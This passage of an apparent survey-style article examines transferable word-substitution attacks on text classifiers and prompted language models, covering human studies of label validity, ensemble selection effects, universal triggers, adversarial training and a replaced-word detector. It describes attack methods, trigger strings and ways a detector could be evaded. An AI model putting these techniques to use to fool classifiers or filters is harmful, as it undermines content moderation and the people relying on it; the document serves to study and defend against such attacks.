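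More importantly, the workers judged whether the meaning had changed, which can happen without changing the correct label. "Nortel Web" would fail their test, yet the story is still about a company's job cuts. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested labels directly, using nine attacks on sentiment classifiers trained on IMDB, MR and Yelp. Each of their 378 participants labelled five altered and five original texts, one at a time and in mixed order, and never saw both versions of the same text. Their labels matched the dataset's for 88.78% of the original texts and 71.86% of the altered ones.

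The table sets their results beside the ratings of swaps in context from Hauser and colleagues, for the four attacks that both studies tested.

| Attack | Average meaning rating (1–7) | Swaps rated above 5 | Readers' labels that matched the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% | 71.1% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | 55.4% |
| No attack | – | – | 88.8% |

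Both studies rank the attacks in the same order, but they suggest very different amounts of damage. Few of TextFooler's swaps preserve the meaning, yet readers gave its texts the original label almost as often as they did unaltered texts, with no statistically significant difference. That supports Jin and colleagues' claim about labels, but with BAE's texts, readers did little better than they would have by guessing.

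Dyrmishi and colleagues describe the remaining 28.14% as texts that readers would put in a different class. That overstates the harm done by the attacks, because readers also disagreed with the dataset's labels on 11.22% of the original texts. The attacks account for the difference of about 17 points. If the damaged texts now express the opposite sentiment as clearly as the originals expressed theirs, the attacks damaged about 22% of texts. If readers could only guess the sentiment of the damaged texts, the figure is about 44%.

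Most of the altered reviews probably kept their label, and a classifier that changes its answer on one of those has made an error, even if the wording is clumsy. Participants marked 60.3% of the altered texts as computer-altered, though, and a scammer or propagandist gains little from a text that gets past a filter but looks wrong to readers. Clumsy wording matters less to someone who wants to find a classifier's faults.

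None of these four studies asked people to label altered news stories. Bad synonyms should change the correct topic label less often than the correct sentiment label, because a news story usually contains many clues to its topic, while the sentiment of a short review may depend on one adjective. Labels in natural language inference are probably the easiest to change. In the SNLI pair about a soccer game, "Some men are playing a sport" follows from the first sentence. If an attack replaced "men" with "servicemen", a synonym in military writing, the first sentence would no longer establish whether the second was true, so the correct label would change from entailment to neutral. The high success rates of the HAWR rules on SNLI therefore need a human check more than the results on AG News do.

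HAWR is also more concerning than the attacks in these studies because it uses its whole budget on every text. It can replace 12 words in a 40-word story, about twice as many as PWWS replaced on average in Chiang and Lee's sample.

### Why transfer favors texts whose label has changed

The human studies sampled texts that had fooled one model. The share whose correct label has changed is probably higher among texts that fool many models. If the correct label has changed, any good classifier should usually give the text its new label, whereas a text that exploits one model's quirk will seldom fool the others.

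Suppose an attacker has 1,000 altered texts. In 100 of them, the replacement changes the correct label. Of the 900 that keep their label, 100 exploit a weakness that all the models share and 800 exploit quirks of the source model. Each target model predicts a label other than the original on 90% of the texts in the first two groups and 20% of those in the third. Within each group, the models' predictions are independent of one another.

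| Texts | Total | Counted as fooling one model | All of three models | All of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label changed | 100 | 90 | 73 | 53 |
| Label kept, shared weakness | 100 | 90 | 73 | 53 |
| Label kept, quirk of the source | 800 | 160 | 6 | 0 |
| Share with a changed label | 10% | 26% | 48% | 50% |

Requiring adversarial texts to fool an ensemble of models filters out those that exploit only one model's quirks. But it can't distinguish texts that exploit a shared weakness from texts whose correct label changed because the replacements altered their meaning, since the models can agree in both cases.

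The same result follows from the odds that a text's correct label has changed. Let *a* be the chance that the next model predicts a different label when the original is no longer correct, and *b* the chance that it does so when the original is still correct. Keeping only the texts that also change this model's prediction multiplies the odds by *a*/*b*. In the example, *b* starts at about 28%, so the first model more than triples the odds. Once the quirks have gone, *b* is close to 90% and further models make little difference.

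The actual proportions could be much better or worse than these, but the effect applies to every method that selects for transfer, including HAWR. A swap that makes reviews more negative will get a high salience, which may be why "average" to "mediocre" ranks highly. For the same reason, the stories that fooled all 63 classifiers are the ones it is most important for a human to check.

*Elephant in the Room* (2020) is one of the few studies to examine both whether altered texts transfer and whether they keep their meaning, which it assesses with human judgments and automatic measures. It finds that most attacks fool their target but often fail to preserve the original label. To test the selection effect directly, researchers could ask readers to label altered texts without telling them how many models each text had fooled. If the effect is strong, agreement with the original label should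 fall as that number rises.

AdvGLUE, a 2021 benchmark of adversarial texts, applies 14 attack methods to several standard language tasks, including sentiment classification and inference. Its texts had to fool models other than the one they were made on, and people then checked the labels. The paper reports that around 90% of the texts the attacks generated either changed the original meaning or misled the human annotators too. This figure covers more than word replacement, so it doesn't give a failure rate for synonym swaps, but it does show why a benchmark of transferable texts can't use transfer as its only filter.

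### Stricter limits on the swaps

Stricter limits on the swaps reduce the attacks' success but don't eliminate it, which suggests that invalid texts explain only part of it. Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's constraints until human judges agreed, on average, that the altered texts kept their meaning. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between an old word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between whole sentences, and added a grammar checker. Across five datasets, the attack success rate against BERT fell from 85.0–95.1% to 5.3–14.8%.

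Removing the limit on word similarity raised the attack's success rate on MR from 10.6% to 52.9%, whereas removing the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6%. Most of TextFooler's success therefore depends on replacing words with ones that are not close synonyms.

Hauser and colleagues found similar drops. When they required a word similarity of at least 0.5 from PWWS, its success rate on AG News fell from 65.0% to 16.4%. TextFooler normally compares each altered sentence with the previous version, so a text can drift far from the original in small steps. Comparing each altered sentence with the original instead cut the success rate from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. Under the strictest limits they tried, the rates were 7.5% and 11.1%.

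BERT is therefore much more robust to close synonyms than the headline figures suggest, but it still makes some errors. The swap from "film" to "films" comes from the stricter version of TextFooler, and any reader would still take the review as advice to skip the film, not as praise.

The remaining success rates don't measure the true share of valid attacks, because the automatic limits are wrong in both directions. Chiang and Lee found that word similarity poorly separated synonyms in the right sense from those in the wrong one, and tended to score other forms of the same word above true synonyms. The grammar checker that Morris and colleagues used found an average of only 0.97 errors in sentences where Chiang and Lee had put about 4.37 verbs into the wrong form. A strict attack may therefore allow bad grammar while rejecting good synonyms. It also rejects swaps such as "Nortel Web", which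 damage a text without changing its label.

Neither Morris and colleagues nor Hauser and colleagues tested their stricter texts on other models. These texts may transfer less well, since the strict version of TextFooler changed only 11.1% of the words in MR reviews, compared with 18.9% for the original, and still stopped as soon as the model made an error. But a close synonym that fooled several models would be better evidence of a shared weakness than many swaps like "average" to "mediocre".

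## Using transferred texts and rules to test and repair a classifier

The owner of a classifier can also use word-replacement rules to find out where it fails. Yuan and colleagues suggest using their HAWR rules to diagnose a model and find biases in its training data. But an attack success rate also counts texts whose correct label has changed and errors that any clumsy rewriting would cause, so a useful test needs human readers to check the labels and a control to measure the effect of clumsy rewriting.

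### The steps of a test

1. Derive the rules from an ensemble that doesn't include the tested classifier. Otherwise some rules may exploit quirks of that classifier instead of weaknesses it shares with other models.
2. Choose a perturbation budget in advance, and apply the rules to texts that the classifier labels correctly.
3. As a control, replace the same number of words in each text with random synonyms from the same substitution sets.
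4. Ask people to label the altered texts on which the classifier changed its prediction.
5. Group the confirmed failures by rule.
6. For each rule, count how often the old word and the new word occur with each label in the training data.

One control can replace random words with random synonyms, to measure how much harm clumsy rewriting does in general. Another can replace the same words as the rules do, but with random synonyms, to show whether the choice of synonym matters or whether losing the original word is enough to fool the classifier.

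Readers should label each text without seeing the original or knowing which texts are altered. They should also label some unaltered texts, because people sometimes disagree with the dataset's labels, as they did on 11% of the original reviews in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a film-review classifier labels 460 of 500 reviews correctly. The owner makes two altered versions of each of those 460, one by applying the transferred rules and the other by swapping in random synonyms.

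| Result | Reviews | Share of the 460 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction changed after random synonyms | 30 | 6.5% |
| Prediction changed after the rules | 160 | 34.8% |
| Prediction changed after the rules, and readers kept the original label | 112 | 24.3% |

The confirmed failure rate is 112/460, or about 24%. With 460 reviews, the 95% margin of error is about four percentage points either way.

The rules changed more than five times as many predictions as the random synonyms did, so most of the failures depend on the particular swaps. The owner can't subtract the control's 30 changed predictions from the rules' 112 confirmed failures, because readers have not checked those 30. If readers kept the original label on 21 of them, the rules would have caused 91 more confirmed failures than the control, a difference of about 20 percentage points.

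Readers gave the other 48 reviews a different label, either because the swaps changed the meaning or because they would have disagreed with the original label anyway. The classifier may also be wrong on some of the 300 reviews where it kept its prediction, since a swap may have changed the correct label. Readers would have to label a sample of these reviews to find out.

This test takes 1,420 queries, one for each original and two more for each of the 460 reviews. Yuan and colleagues found that PWWS needed about 98 queries per text on MR, so running it on 460 reviews would take about 45,000. The owner can also run the same altered reviews through every new version of the classifier, whereas a direct attack makes different texts for each version.

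### Tracing failures to the training data

If several rules have altered one review, the owner can restore the original words one at a time to see which bring back the correct label. Sometimes the label changes back only when several words are restored together. The table shows what the owner might find for some rules that apply to positive reviews, again with invented numbers.

| Rule | Confirmed failures | Old word in training reviews (positive / negative) | New word in training reviews (positive / negative) |
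|---|---|---|---|
| film → movie | 41 | 900 / 600 | 500 / 1,000 |
| flaws → flaw | 14 | 30 / 0 | 2 / 38 |
| glorious → splendiferous | 6 | 20 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| clever → ingenious | 5 | 40 / 10 | 20 / 5 |

The large counts for "film" and "movie" suggest a real habit of reviewers, whereas replacing "glorious" with "splendiferous" may just remove the evidence that "glorious" gave. "Clever" and "ingenious" are both 80% positive, so their counts don't explain the failures. The cause might be the pre-trained vectors, the tokenization or the surrounding words.

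The counts are more useful here than PMI, which doesn't show how common a word is. The owner of a classifier usually has the training data, but an outsider testing a commercial service usually doesn't and has to stop after grouping the failures by rule.

### What a pass leaves open

A classifier that resists one set of rules may still be fooled by an attack aimed at it directly. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on AG News, the genetic attack fooled BERT about twice as often as the HAWR rules did. Even if the genetic attack succeeded on every text where the rules did, about half of its successes were on texts where the rules failed. On MR, the same calculation gives more than a third.

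A classifier may also pass because the ensemble was a poor match for it. Rules from word-based models could easily miss the weaknesses of a character-based classifier, since adversarial texts seldom transfer between the two types of model.

A failed direct attack doesn't prove robustness either. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, attacked a RoBERTa classifier that detects AI-written text. They used BERT to propose word replacements and kept whichever lowered the classifier's score most. On 49 of 50 texts, no replacement lowered the score enough to be worth making. They interpret this as a sign that the classifier relies on evidence spread across the whole text, which would make it hard to fool with a few swaps. But the attack could also have failed because the classifier was so confident that its score barely changed when its logits did, or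 because the greedy search missed replacements that only work in combination.

### Universal triggers

A word-replacement rule applies only to texts that contain the word it replaces. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) looks for short sequences of words that cause a chosen prediction when added to any text.

Their search starts by putting a filler sequence such as "the the the" in front of each text in a batch. It computes the gradient of the loss for the desired label with respect to each trigger word's vector, averaged over the batch. Replacing a word with vector **e** with a candidate with vector **e**′ changes the loss by about (**e**′ − **e**) · ∇*L*. The search finds the candidates with the lowest values, tests them on the batch, and repeats the process on further batches.

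For sentiment, Wallace and colleagues excluded words that express an opinion from their triggers, since adding "amazing" to a negative review would prove little. Searching on a BiLSTM, they found that "zoning tapping fiennes" lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and "comedy comedy blutarsky" lowered it on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. A single trigger word lowered accuracy on positive reviews to 46%.

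On SNLI, they used the averaged gradients of two models, ESIM and the decomposable attention model, to search for single words to put in front of the second sentence of each pair. They then tried the same words on a third model not used in the search. The table gives accuracy on pairs labelled entailment.

| Added word | ESIM | Decomposable attention | Decomposable attention with ELMo (held out) |
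|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.49% | 89.46% | 90.88% |
| nobody | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| sad | 1.51% | 0.50% | 0.71% |
| championship | 0.83% | 0.06% | 0.77% |

Across the five best trigger words, accuracy fell slightly more on the held-out model than on the two source models. But the held-out model has the same design as one of the source models and was trained on the same sentence pairs, so this is a fairly easy test of transfer.

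Adding "nobody" to the front of a sentence made the decomposable attention model label 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions. A likely reason is that crowd workers often used the word when they had to write a sentence that contradicted a photo caption. Wallace and colleagues link their triggers to known biases in SNLI. The result still needs careful interpretation, because a human reader might also take "nobody" as a negation. That objection doesn't apply to "championship", which doesn't suggest negation.

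*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out that simple checks can catch ungrammatical triggers such as "zoning tapping fiennes". This limits their use in real attacks, but not in tests. Testers can use triggers to show that a few words can outweigh almost anything else in a text, and rules to show that a classifier treats two similar words differently.

### CheckList

CheckList depends on a person's ideas instead of a search. It is a method and a software tool for testing language models, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*. The tester fills in a table with linguistic abilities, such as handling negation, on one side and types of test on the other. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes three types:

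- A minimum functionality test checks one behavior with simple examples, such as whether a sentiment classifier labels "not good" negative.
- An invariance test changes a text in a way that should leave its label the same.
- A directional expectation test changes a text in a way that should move its label in a known direction.

A word-replacement rule is a kind of invariance test. If readers find that a rule changes the meaning, it may still work as a directional test. For example, replacing "average" with "mediocre" should not make the classifier rate a review as more positive.

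In a user study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many faults. CheckList also helped a team find new faults in its commercial sentiment model, which the team had already tested extensively. But a person still has to think of each behavior to test, and few would think of comparing "flaws" with "flaw".

| Method | What it requires | What a failure shows | What it can miss |
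|---|---|---|---|
| Word-replacement rules | An ensemble and training texts | The classifier treats near-synonyms differently | Faults that the ensemble doesn't share |
| Universal triggers | Gradients from a source model | A few added words can outweigh the rest of the text | Faults that appear only in certain contexts |
| CheckList | A tester's knowledge of language | The classifier lacks a particular ability | Faults that nobody thinks to test |

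### Adding training examples built from the rules

The most direct repair is to copy training texts, apply the rules to the copies, and retrain the classifier with the copies added under their original labels. In the invented example, the owner could copy the 30 positive reviews that contain "flaws" and change the word to "flaw" in each copy. The table shows how the counts would change.

| Training data | Reviews with "flaws" (positive / negative) | Reviews with "flaw" (positive / negative) |
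|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 / 0 | 2 / 38 |
| With "flaws" → "flaw" copies of positive reviews | 30 / 0 | 32 / 38 |
| With copies in both directions, for both labels | 32 / 38 | 32 / 38 |

Copying only the positive reviews makes "flaw" nearly neutral, but "flaws" still occurs only in positive reviews, so an attacker could make a negative review look positive by changing "flaw" to "flaws". Copying in both directions gives the two words the same counts, so swapping one for the other doesn't change the evidence from word counts.

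After this repair, the classifier can no longer use the difference between "flaws" and "flaw", which helped it on ordinary reviews. The owner should therefore compare accuracy on unaltered reviews before and after retraining. The copies should use only swaps that readers accepted, because a positive copy with "mediocre" in place of "average" could teach the classifier that "mediocre" is praise.

Yuan and colleagues did not retrain any classifier on their rules, so their study doesn't show how well retraining works. A good test of a retrained classifier would start with rules left out of the retraining, because the classifier has already learned to resist the others. It would then use new rules from an ensemble trained on the enlarged dataset, and finally a direct attack.

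### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer attacks a classifier, adds the adversarial texts to the training data with their original labels, and retrains the classifier.

*SEP-Attack* gives some evidence that the gains extend to attacks not used in training. On AG News, training BERT on texts from HotFlip nearly halved the success rates of both HAWR and the paper's own attack, but the paper's attack still usually succeeded on IMDB.

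In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) tested more combinations of training and attack on Bangla sentiment classifiers. They fine-tuned five pre-trained Transformers on four datasets and trained each in three ways: with paraphrases, with texts translated into English and back, and with adversarial texts of all kinds. They then ran five attacks. The table gives the average success rates of four of them against the trained models. The fifth, their own word-swap attack, almost never worked.

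| Attack | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on back-translations | Trained on all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 16.4% | 15.4% | 14.1% |
| Back-translation | 22.9% | 20.9% | 20.7% |
| TextFooler | 33.5% | 32.0% | 30.9% |
| BAE | 56.2% | 54.8% | 51.7% |

Training on all kinds of adversarial text gave the lowest rates, but the differences were small. Models trained on back-translations resisted the paraphrase attack slightly better than models trained on paraphrases. Ahmed and colleagues take such results as a sign that protection against one attack carries over to others.

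The same pattern would appear if the training had hardly helped. Ahmed and colleagues give no success rates for the models before adversarial training, so, as they acknowledge, these figures don't measure how much the training helped. They also used one random seed and no human readers. If BAE damages texts in Bangla as badly as it does in English, the classifier may have been right to change its prediction in many of the attack's successes.

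The choice of pre-trained model made a much larger difference than the training. BAE succeeded 40.2% of the time against MuRIL, a model for Indian languages, and 64.2% against BanglishBERT, a gap of 24 points. The gap between the best and worst training was 4.5 points. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that MuRIL benefits from a broader sub-word vocabulary. This would fit the 63-model study, where tokenization was important, but they didn't test the vocabulary's effect separately from that of MuRIL's other features.

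### Detecting replaced words

An owner who can't retrain a classifier may be able to screen its inputs instead. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a pre-trained model called ELECTRA. During training, a small network replaced some words in ordinary texts with plausible alternatives, and ELECTRA learned to spot the replacements, which leave traces similar to those of a word-replacement attack.

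The detector works in four steps.

1. ELECTRA estimates how likely it is that each token is a replacement.
2. The detector masks the five most suspicious tokens.
3. It sends the original and masked texts to the classifier and compares the two probabilities for the label that the original text received.
4. It flags the text if the squared difference is above 0.09, which means that the probability changed by more than 0.3.

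In one example, TextFooler or a similar attack changed "fraud squad chief" in a news story to "hoax battalion leiter", which changed the classifier's label from Sci/Tech to World, at 54% confidence. After masking, the classifier gave Sci/Tech a probability of 96%, so the probability of World fell by at least 0.5, from 54% to at most 4%. The square of that drop is at least 0.25, well above the threshold.

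Zhu and colleagues tested the method on adversarial texts made to fool BERT. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that a random adversarial text gets a higher suspicion score than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%. The table compares RTD-Guard with two simpler detectors on AG News. One replaces rare words with common synonyms, and the other uses the language model GPT-2 to measure how surprising a text is.

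| Attack | RTD-Guard | Rare-word replacement | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 98.4% | 84.2% | 88.6% |
| PWWS | 98.3% | 91.0% | 86.9% |
| BAE | 97.8% | 71.6% | 66.3% |
| Stricter TextFooler | 97.5% | 72.9% | 65.9% |

Replacing rare words works best against PWWS, which often picks obscure synonyms from WordNet. RTD-Guard does well against all four attacks, with an AUC of 96.5% to 98.9% across AG News, IMDB and Yelp. Because it needs no adversarial texts for training, these results are better evidence of protection against unfamiliar attacks than the results for Bangla.

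A detector that catches most adversarial texts can still raise many false alarms. With the threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary texts, RTD-Guard caught 98.1% of the PWWS texts on AG News. Suppose 100 of 10,000 incoming texts are adversarial. At these rates, the detector would flag about 98 of them and 990 ordinary texts, so only about 9% of the flagged texts would be adversarial. RTD-Guard also took 35.3 seconds to check 2,444 texts, about four times as long as classifying them.

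The method relies partly on adversarial texts lying just past the classifier's decision boundary, where masking a few words restores the original label. Texts made to transfer may lie further past it. HAWR also often replaces more than five words, so masking five tokens could leave enough replacements to keep the wrong label. The probability would then change little, and the detector would miss the text. Zhu and colleagues did not test transferred texts, or an attacker who knows about the detector and avoids words that ELECTRA would flag. Even when the detector catches an adversarial text, it does not fix the classifier's weaknesses.

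### Robustly trained models that fail together

Repairs can make separate models more alike. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in image classifiers and in systems that answer questions about images, but they did not test text classifiers.

To compare two models, they used each model's gradient to mark every color value in an image as sensitive in the positive direction, in the negative direction, or not at all. They then measured the cosine similarity between the two models' sensitivity maps. It was close to zero for ordinary classifiers but consistently positive for adversarially trained ones, even when their architectures differed.

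Adversarial images followed the same pattern. The attacker could change each color value by at most 4 on a scale of 255. Direct attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 succeeded 32.2% of the time. Images made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the adversarially trained one only 0.4% of the time, but images made on three adversarially trained models with other architectures fooled it 6.8% to 7.4% of the time. Similar training therefore mattered more for transfer than similar architecture.

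Transferred images had an average success rate of 5.8% across all pairs of the four adversarially trained classifiers. For each pair, the transfer rate was between 10% and 32% of the rate for a direct attack on the target. The models shared some of their remaining weaknesses, but most attacks on one failed on another.

The overlap was greater among three adversarially trained image encoders, the components that turn an image into numbers for a question-answering system. Transferred attacks succeeded between 43% and 91% as often as direct ones. All three encoders have the same architecture, which may explain part of the overlap. But images made to fool an ordinary encoder with that architecture fooled the adversarially trained ones at most 0.6% of the time.

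The highest rates came from attacks on purifiers, programs that try to remove an attacker's changes before an image reaches the classifier. Images made to get past one purifier fooled the classifier 80.4% of the time on average when it was tested with each of eight other purifiers and with none. Wang and colleagues used the same classifier throughout, so an attacker who didn't know the classifier would probably do worse.

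Text classifiers repaired with the same rules might also come to share their remaining weaknesses. An owner who uses two such classifiers to check each other should not assume that they will fail on different texts. The owner could test this by attacking one repaired classifier directly, trying the resulting texts on the other, and comparing the transfer rate with the rate before the repair.

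## Transfer to large language models used as classifiers

A large language model can classify texts without training on labelled examples. The user writes an instruction, called a prompt, that describes the task and lists the labels, and the model replies with one of those labels. Because such a classifier is not fitted to the AG News or Yelp training sets, researchers can use it to test why adversarial texts transfer.

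| What the replacement exploits | Should it change a prompted model's answer? | Would readers keep the original label? |
|---|---|---|
| A quirk of one source model | Rarely | Yes |
| Word counts peculiar to one dataset | Rarely | Yes |
| Habits found in most writing | Often | Yes |
| A real change of meaning | Often, and rightly | No |

The explanations in the last two rows predict the same behavior, so only human readers can tell them apart. The test may also be contaminated, because AG News and Yelp are public and the web text used to train a language model may have included parts of them, with labels.

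### Success rates on three language models

*SEP-Attack* tests its weighted ensemble attack on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. The source models were apparently ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a CNN, as in its tests on commercial services. The table also includes BERT, trained on each dataset, for comparison.

| Target | Accuracy, AG News | Weighted ensemble | HAWR | Accuracy, Yelp | Weighted ensemble | HAWR |
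|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 81.6% | 38.7% | 18.8% | 94.2% | 65.0% | 12.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 75.0% | 41.6% | 20.4% | 93.6% | 72.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.4% | 32.3% | 15.6% | 95.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% |
| BERT | 93.0% | 58.8% | 22.4% | 97.1% | 93.0% | 42.7% |

The accuracies are for unaltered texts. On AG News the language models are much less accurate than BERT, probably because a prompt doesn't specify how this dataset separates, say, Business from Sci/Tech. The attack success rate leaves out the stories that a model misclassified before the attack, and those are likely to be the borderline ones. Llama was therefore tested on a clearer set of stories than BERT was, which makes it look more robust. Llama labelled the original and every altered version correctly for about 50% of all stories, and BERT for about 38%. That 12-point gap is smaller than the 20-point gap between their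 attack success rates. On Yelp the accuracies are close, so the comparison is fairer.

The weighted ensemble attack again counts as successful if any of ten altered versions fools the target. If the versions were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would need only about a 5% chance of fooling Llama on AG News, and 10% on Yelp, to produce the reported success rates. Some of these successes may also be random errors, because a language model can, depending on its settings, give different answers to the same prompt. A model that gave a random wrong answer 2% of the time would err at least once in ten attempts on 18% of texts. *SEP-Attack* reports neither the prompts nor these settings.

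Random errors and harmless rewording probably explain only a small part of the results, though. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tested an older attack in which a language model follows fixed instructions to add typos, swap in synonyms or paraphrase the text. It fooled GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B at most 1.15% of the time on tasks such as detecting spam and toxic comments. This is only a rough control, because the models and tasks differ from those in *SEP-Attack*. Still, it suggests that edits must be well targeted or seriously damage the text to mislead a large model often.

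### Dataset patterns or changed meaning

HAWR rules average a swap's effect over every training text that contains the word, so they should depend heavily on patterns in the dataset. The next table compares average success rates against the three trained classifiers (BERT, LSTM and CNN) and the three prompted language models. It also includes Kwon and Lee's ensemble version of TextFooler.

| Attack | AG News, trained | AG News, prompted | Yelp, trained | Yelp, prompted |
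|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble | 61.9% | 37.5% | 89.8% | 67.4% |
| HAWR | 22.7% | 18.3% | 49.4% | 16.3% |
| Ensemble TextFooler | 11.8% | 13.2% | 28.2% | 14.1% |

On Yelp, HAWR lost two-thirds of its success when the target was a prompted language model, while the weighted ensemble attack lost only a quarter. One would expect this if HAWR's rules mostly exploited links between words and labels that the language models had never learned, and the ensemble attack's texts, which are made one at a time, relied more on something else.

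On AG News, HAWR lost only a fifth of its success. Yuan and colleagues' rules built from word counts alone also suggest that word counts matter more for sentiment than for news, since those rules came much closer to HAWR's success on film reviews than on news. If they do, rules for sentiment should lose more when the target model hasn't learned those counts. But HAWR was weak on AG News to begin with, and the language models were unsure of that dataset's categories, so even a poorly chosen word swap could sometimes have changed the label a model gave a story.

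Transfer to language models also varies with the dataset for inputs other than text. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026) found this with altered records of network traffic.

Another possible explanation for the Yelp result is that fooling language models takes a stronger attack than fooling the trained classifiers. Ensemble TextFooler lost half its success even though it searches each text separately and uses no rules. The weighted ensemble attack keeps replacing words after its source models err, so its texts may lie far enough past the decision boundary to fool a more robust target too. Weaker attacks would then lose a larger share of their success even if they exploited the same patterns.

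Changes of meaning are the more serious problem, because *SEP-Attack* reports no human check. Its sample texts, made against BERT, include a film review in which an "engaging" story becomes an "implicate" one and characters are "disproved" instead of "challenged". Swaps like these don't clearly reverse the verdict, but they remove much of the praise a reader would have relied on. Suppose that for 40% of the Yelp reviews at least one of the ten versions really did change the verdict, and that Llama classified every version correctly. The test would still count Llama as fooled on those reviews, and they would make up more than half of its 65%.

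The results therefore count against the idea that the weighted ensemble attack works only through one dataset's word counts. They don't show how much of the attack's remaining effect comes from patterns in general writing and how much from damage to the text. Having readers label the altered Yelp reviews would answer most of that question. Running Yuan and colleagues' word-count rules on the same language models would also help.

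### A source model trained without labels

An attacker can also train the source model without the dataset's labels. *No Query, No Access, Yet Dangerous* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack, called VDBA. The attacker has only the texts to be altered and never queries the target while preparing the attack.

1. As in CEMA, the attacker clusters the texts into two groups and trains a source model to predict a text's group.
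2. The attacker divides each group again and trains further source models on the smaller groups, eight models in all.
3. Five existing attacks try to fool each source model. The attacker discards any altered text whose cosine similarity to the original is below 0.85, or that lowers the source model's probability for the text's group by less than 0.35.
4. Each remaining text gets a score equal to three times that fall in probability plus the similarity. The attacker sends the target the text with the highest score.

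VDBA clusters texts using only the texts themselves, while CEMA also uses the target's answers to 100 texts. The minimum fall of 0.35 guards against texts that only just cross a source model's decision boundary. VDBA gets only one attempt per text, unlike the attack in *SEP-Attack*.

Wang, Liang and colleagues tested it on SST5, a set of film-review sentences graded on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive", and on Emotion, a set of Twitter messages labelled with six emotions. Two of the five targets, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), were trained classifiers. The other three were given only a prompt listing the labels.

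| Target | SST5 | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 52.1% | 43.2% |
| RoBERTa | 45.0% | 42.1% |
| GPT-4o | 35.4% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.9% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2 | 46.0% | 36.4% |

On SST5, Qwen2 did no better than RoBERTa. The source models had never seen the dataset's labels, so they could not have learned which words go with which labels. Something else must have misled the language models, such as a broad contrast between kinds of text that clustering can find, or damage to the wording.

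When Wang, Liang and colleagues trained the source models on a different emotion dataset with 28 labels, the attack's success rate against DistilBERT fell only from 52.1% to 50.4% on SST5, but from 43.2% to 33.6% on Emotion. The altered texts were also less similar to their originals, so larger changes may have offset part of the loss from using poorer source models.

The success rates are hard to interpret. The paper divides successes by all the altered texts, not only those whose originals the target had labelled correctly, and gives no accuracy for the language models on unaltered texts. It also seems to count any change in the answer as a success. In one test, the target was a RoBERTa classifier that sorts questions into six types, and the attack had a 19.4% success rate on film-review sentences. Those sentences have no correct question type, so the figure can only count changed answers.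 When the target chose among 28 emotions, the rate rose to 85.7%. Many of those labels are close in meaning, so a small change of wording can easily change which one the target picks. A change from "positive" to "very positive" on SST5 would also count as a success.

The five attacks include one that misspells words, so VDBA doesn't measure word replacement alone. Wang, Liang and colleagues didn't ask people to label the altered texts either, and their figures suggest that the attacks succeeded partly because they changed the texts more. When they increased the rounds of clustering from one to four, the success rate against RoBERTa on SST5 rose from 32.3% to 58.4%, while the average similarity to the original fell from 0.962 to 0.916.

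### Language models as source models

Both papers use small classifiers as source models, but an attacker who expects the target to be a language model could use another language model as the source. *DecodingTrust* (2023), an early assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, did this with Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna, which are openly available models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

| Texts | GPT-4's accuracy | GPT-3.5's accuracy |
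|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE | 78.18% | 67.37% |
| Texts made against Alpaca | 55.64% | 49.23% |

AdvGLUE, the 2021 benchmark, predates these models. The newer texts lowered GPT-4's accuracy by a further 22.5 points and GPT-3.5's by 18.1. Texts may well transfer better when the model they were made against resembles the target, as they did among the 63 classifiers, but the two sets contain different texts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the source model. Texts made against Alpaca transferred better than those made against the other two models, even though Alpaca was the smallest of the three.

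AdvGLUE also mixes word-level changes with sentence-level and human-written ones. GPT-4 made more errors on the sentence-level changes than on the word-level ones, and for GPT-3.5 word-level changes were the least effective kind. The AdvGLUE accuracies are therefore weak evidence about synonyms in particular. *DecodingTrust* also found that changing the task description or system prompt did not significantly affect robustness, so the prompts missing from *SEP-Attack* may not matter much.

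### Size and robustness

All the language models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, and current models are several generations ahead. No word-replacement results have turned up for models released in 2025 or 2026. Newer models classify ordinary text better, but that doesn't show how well they would classify altered text.

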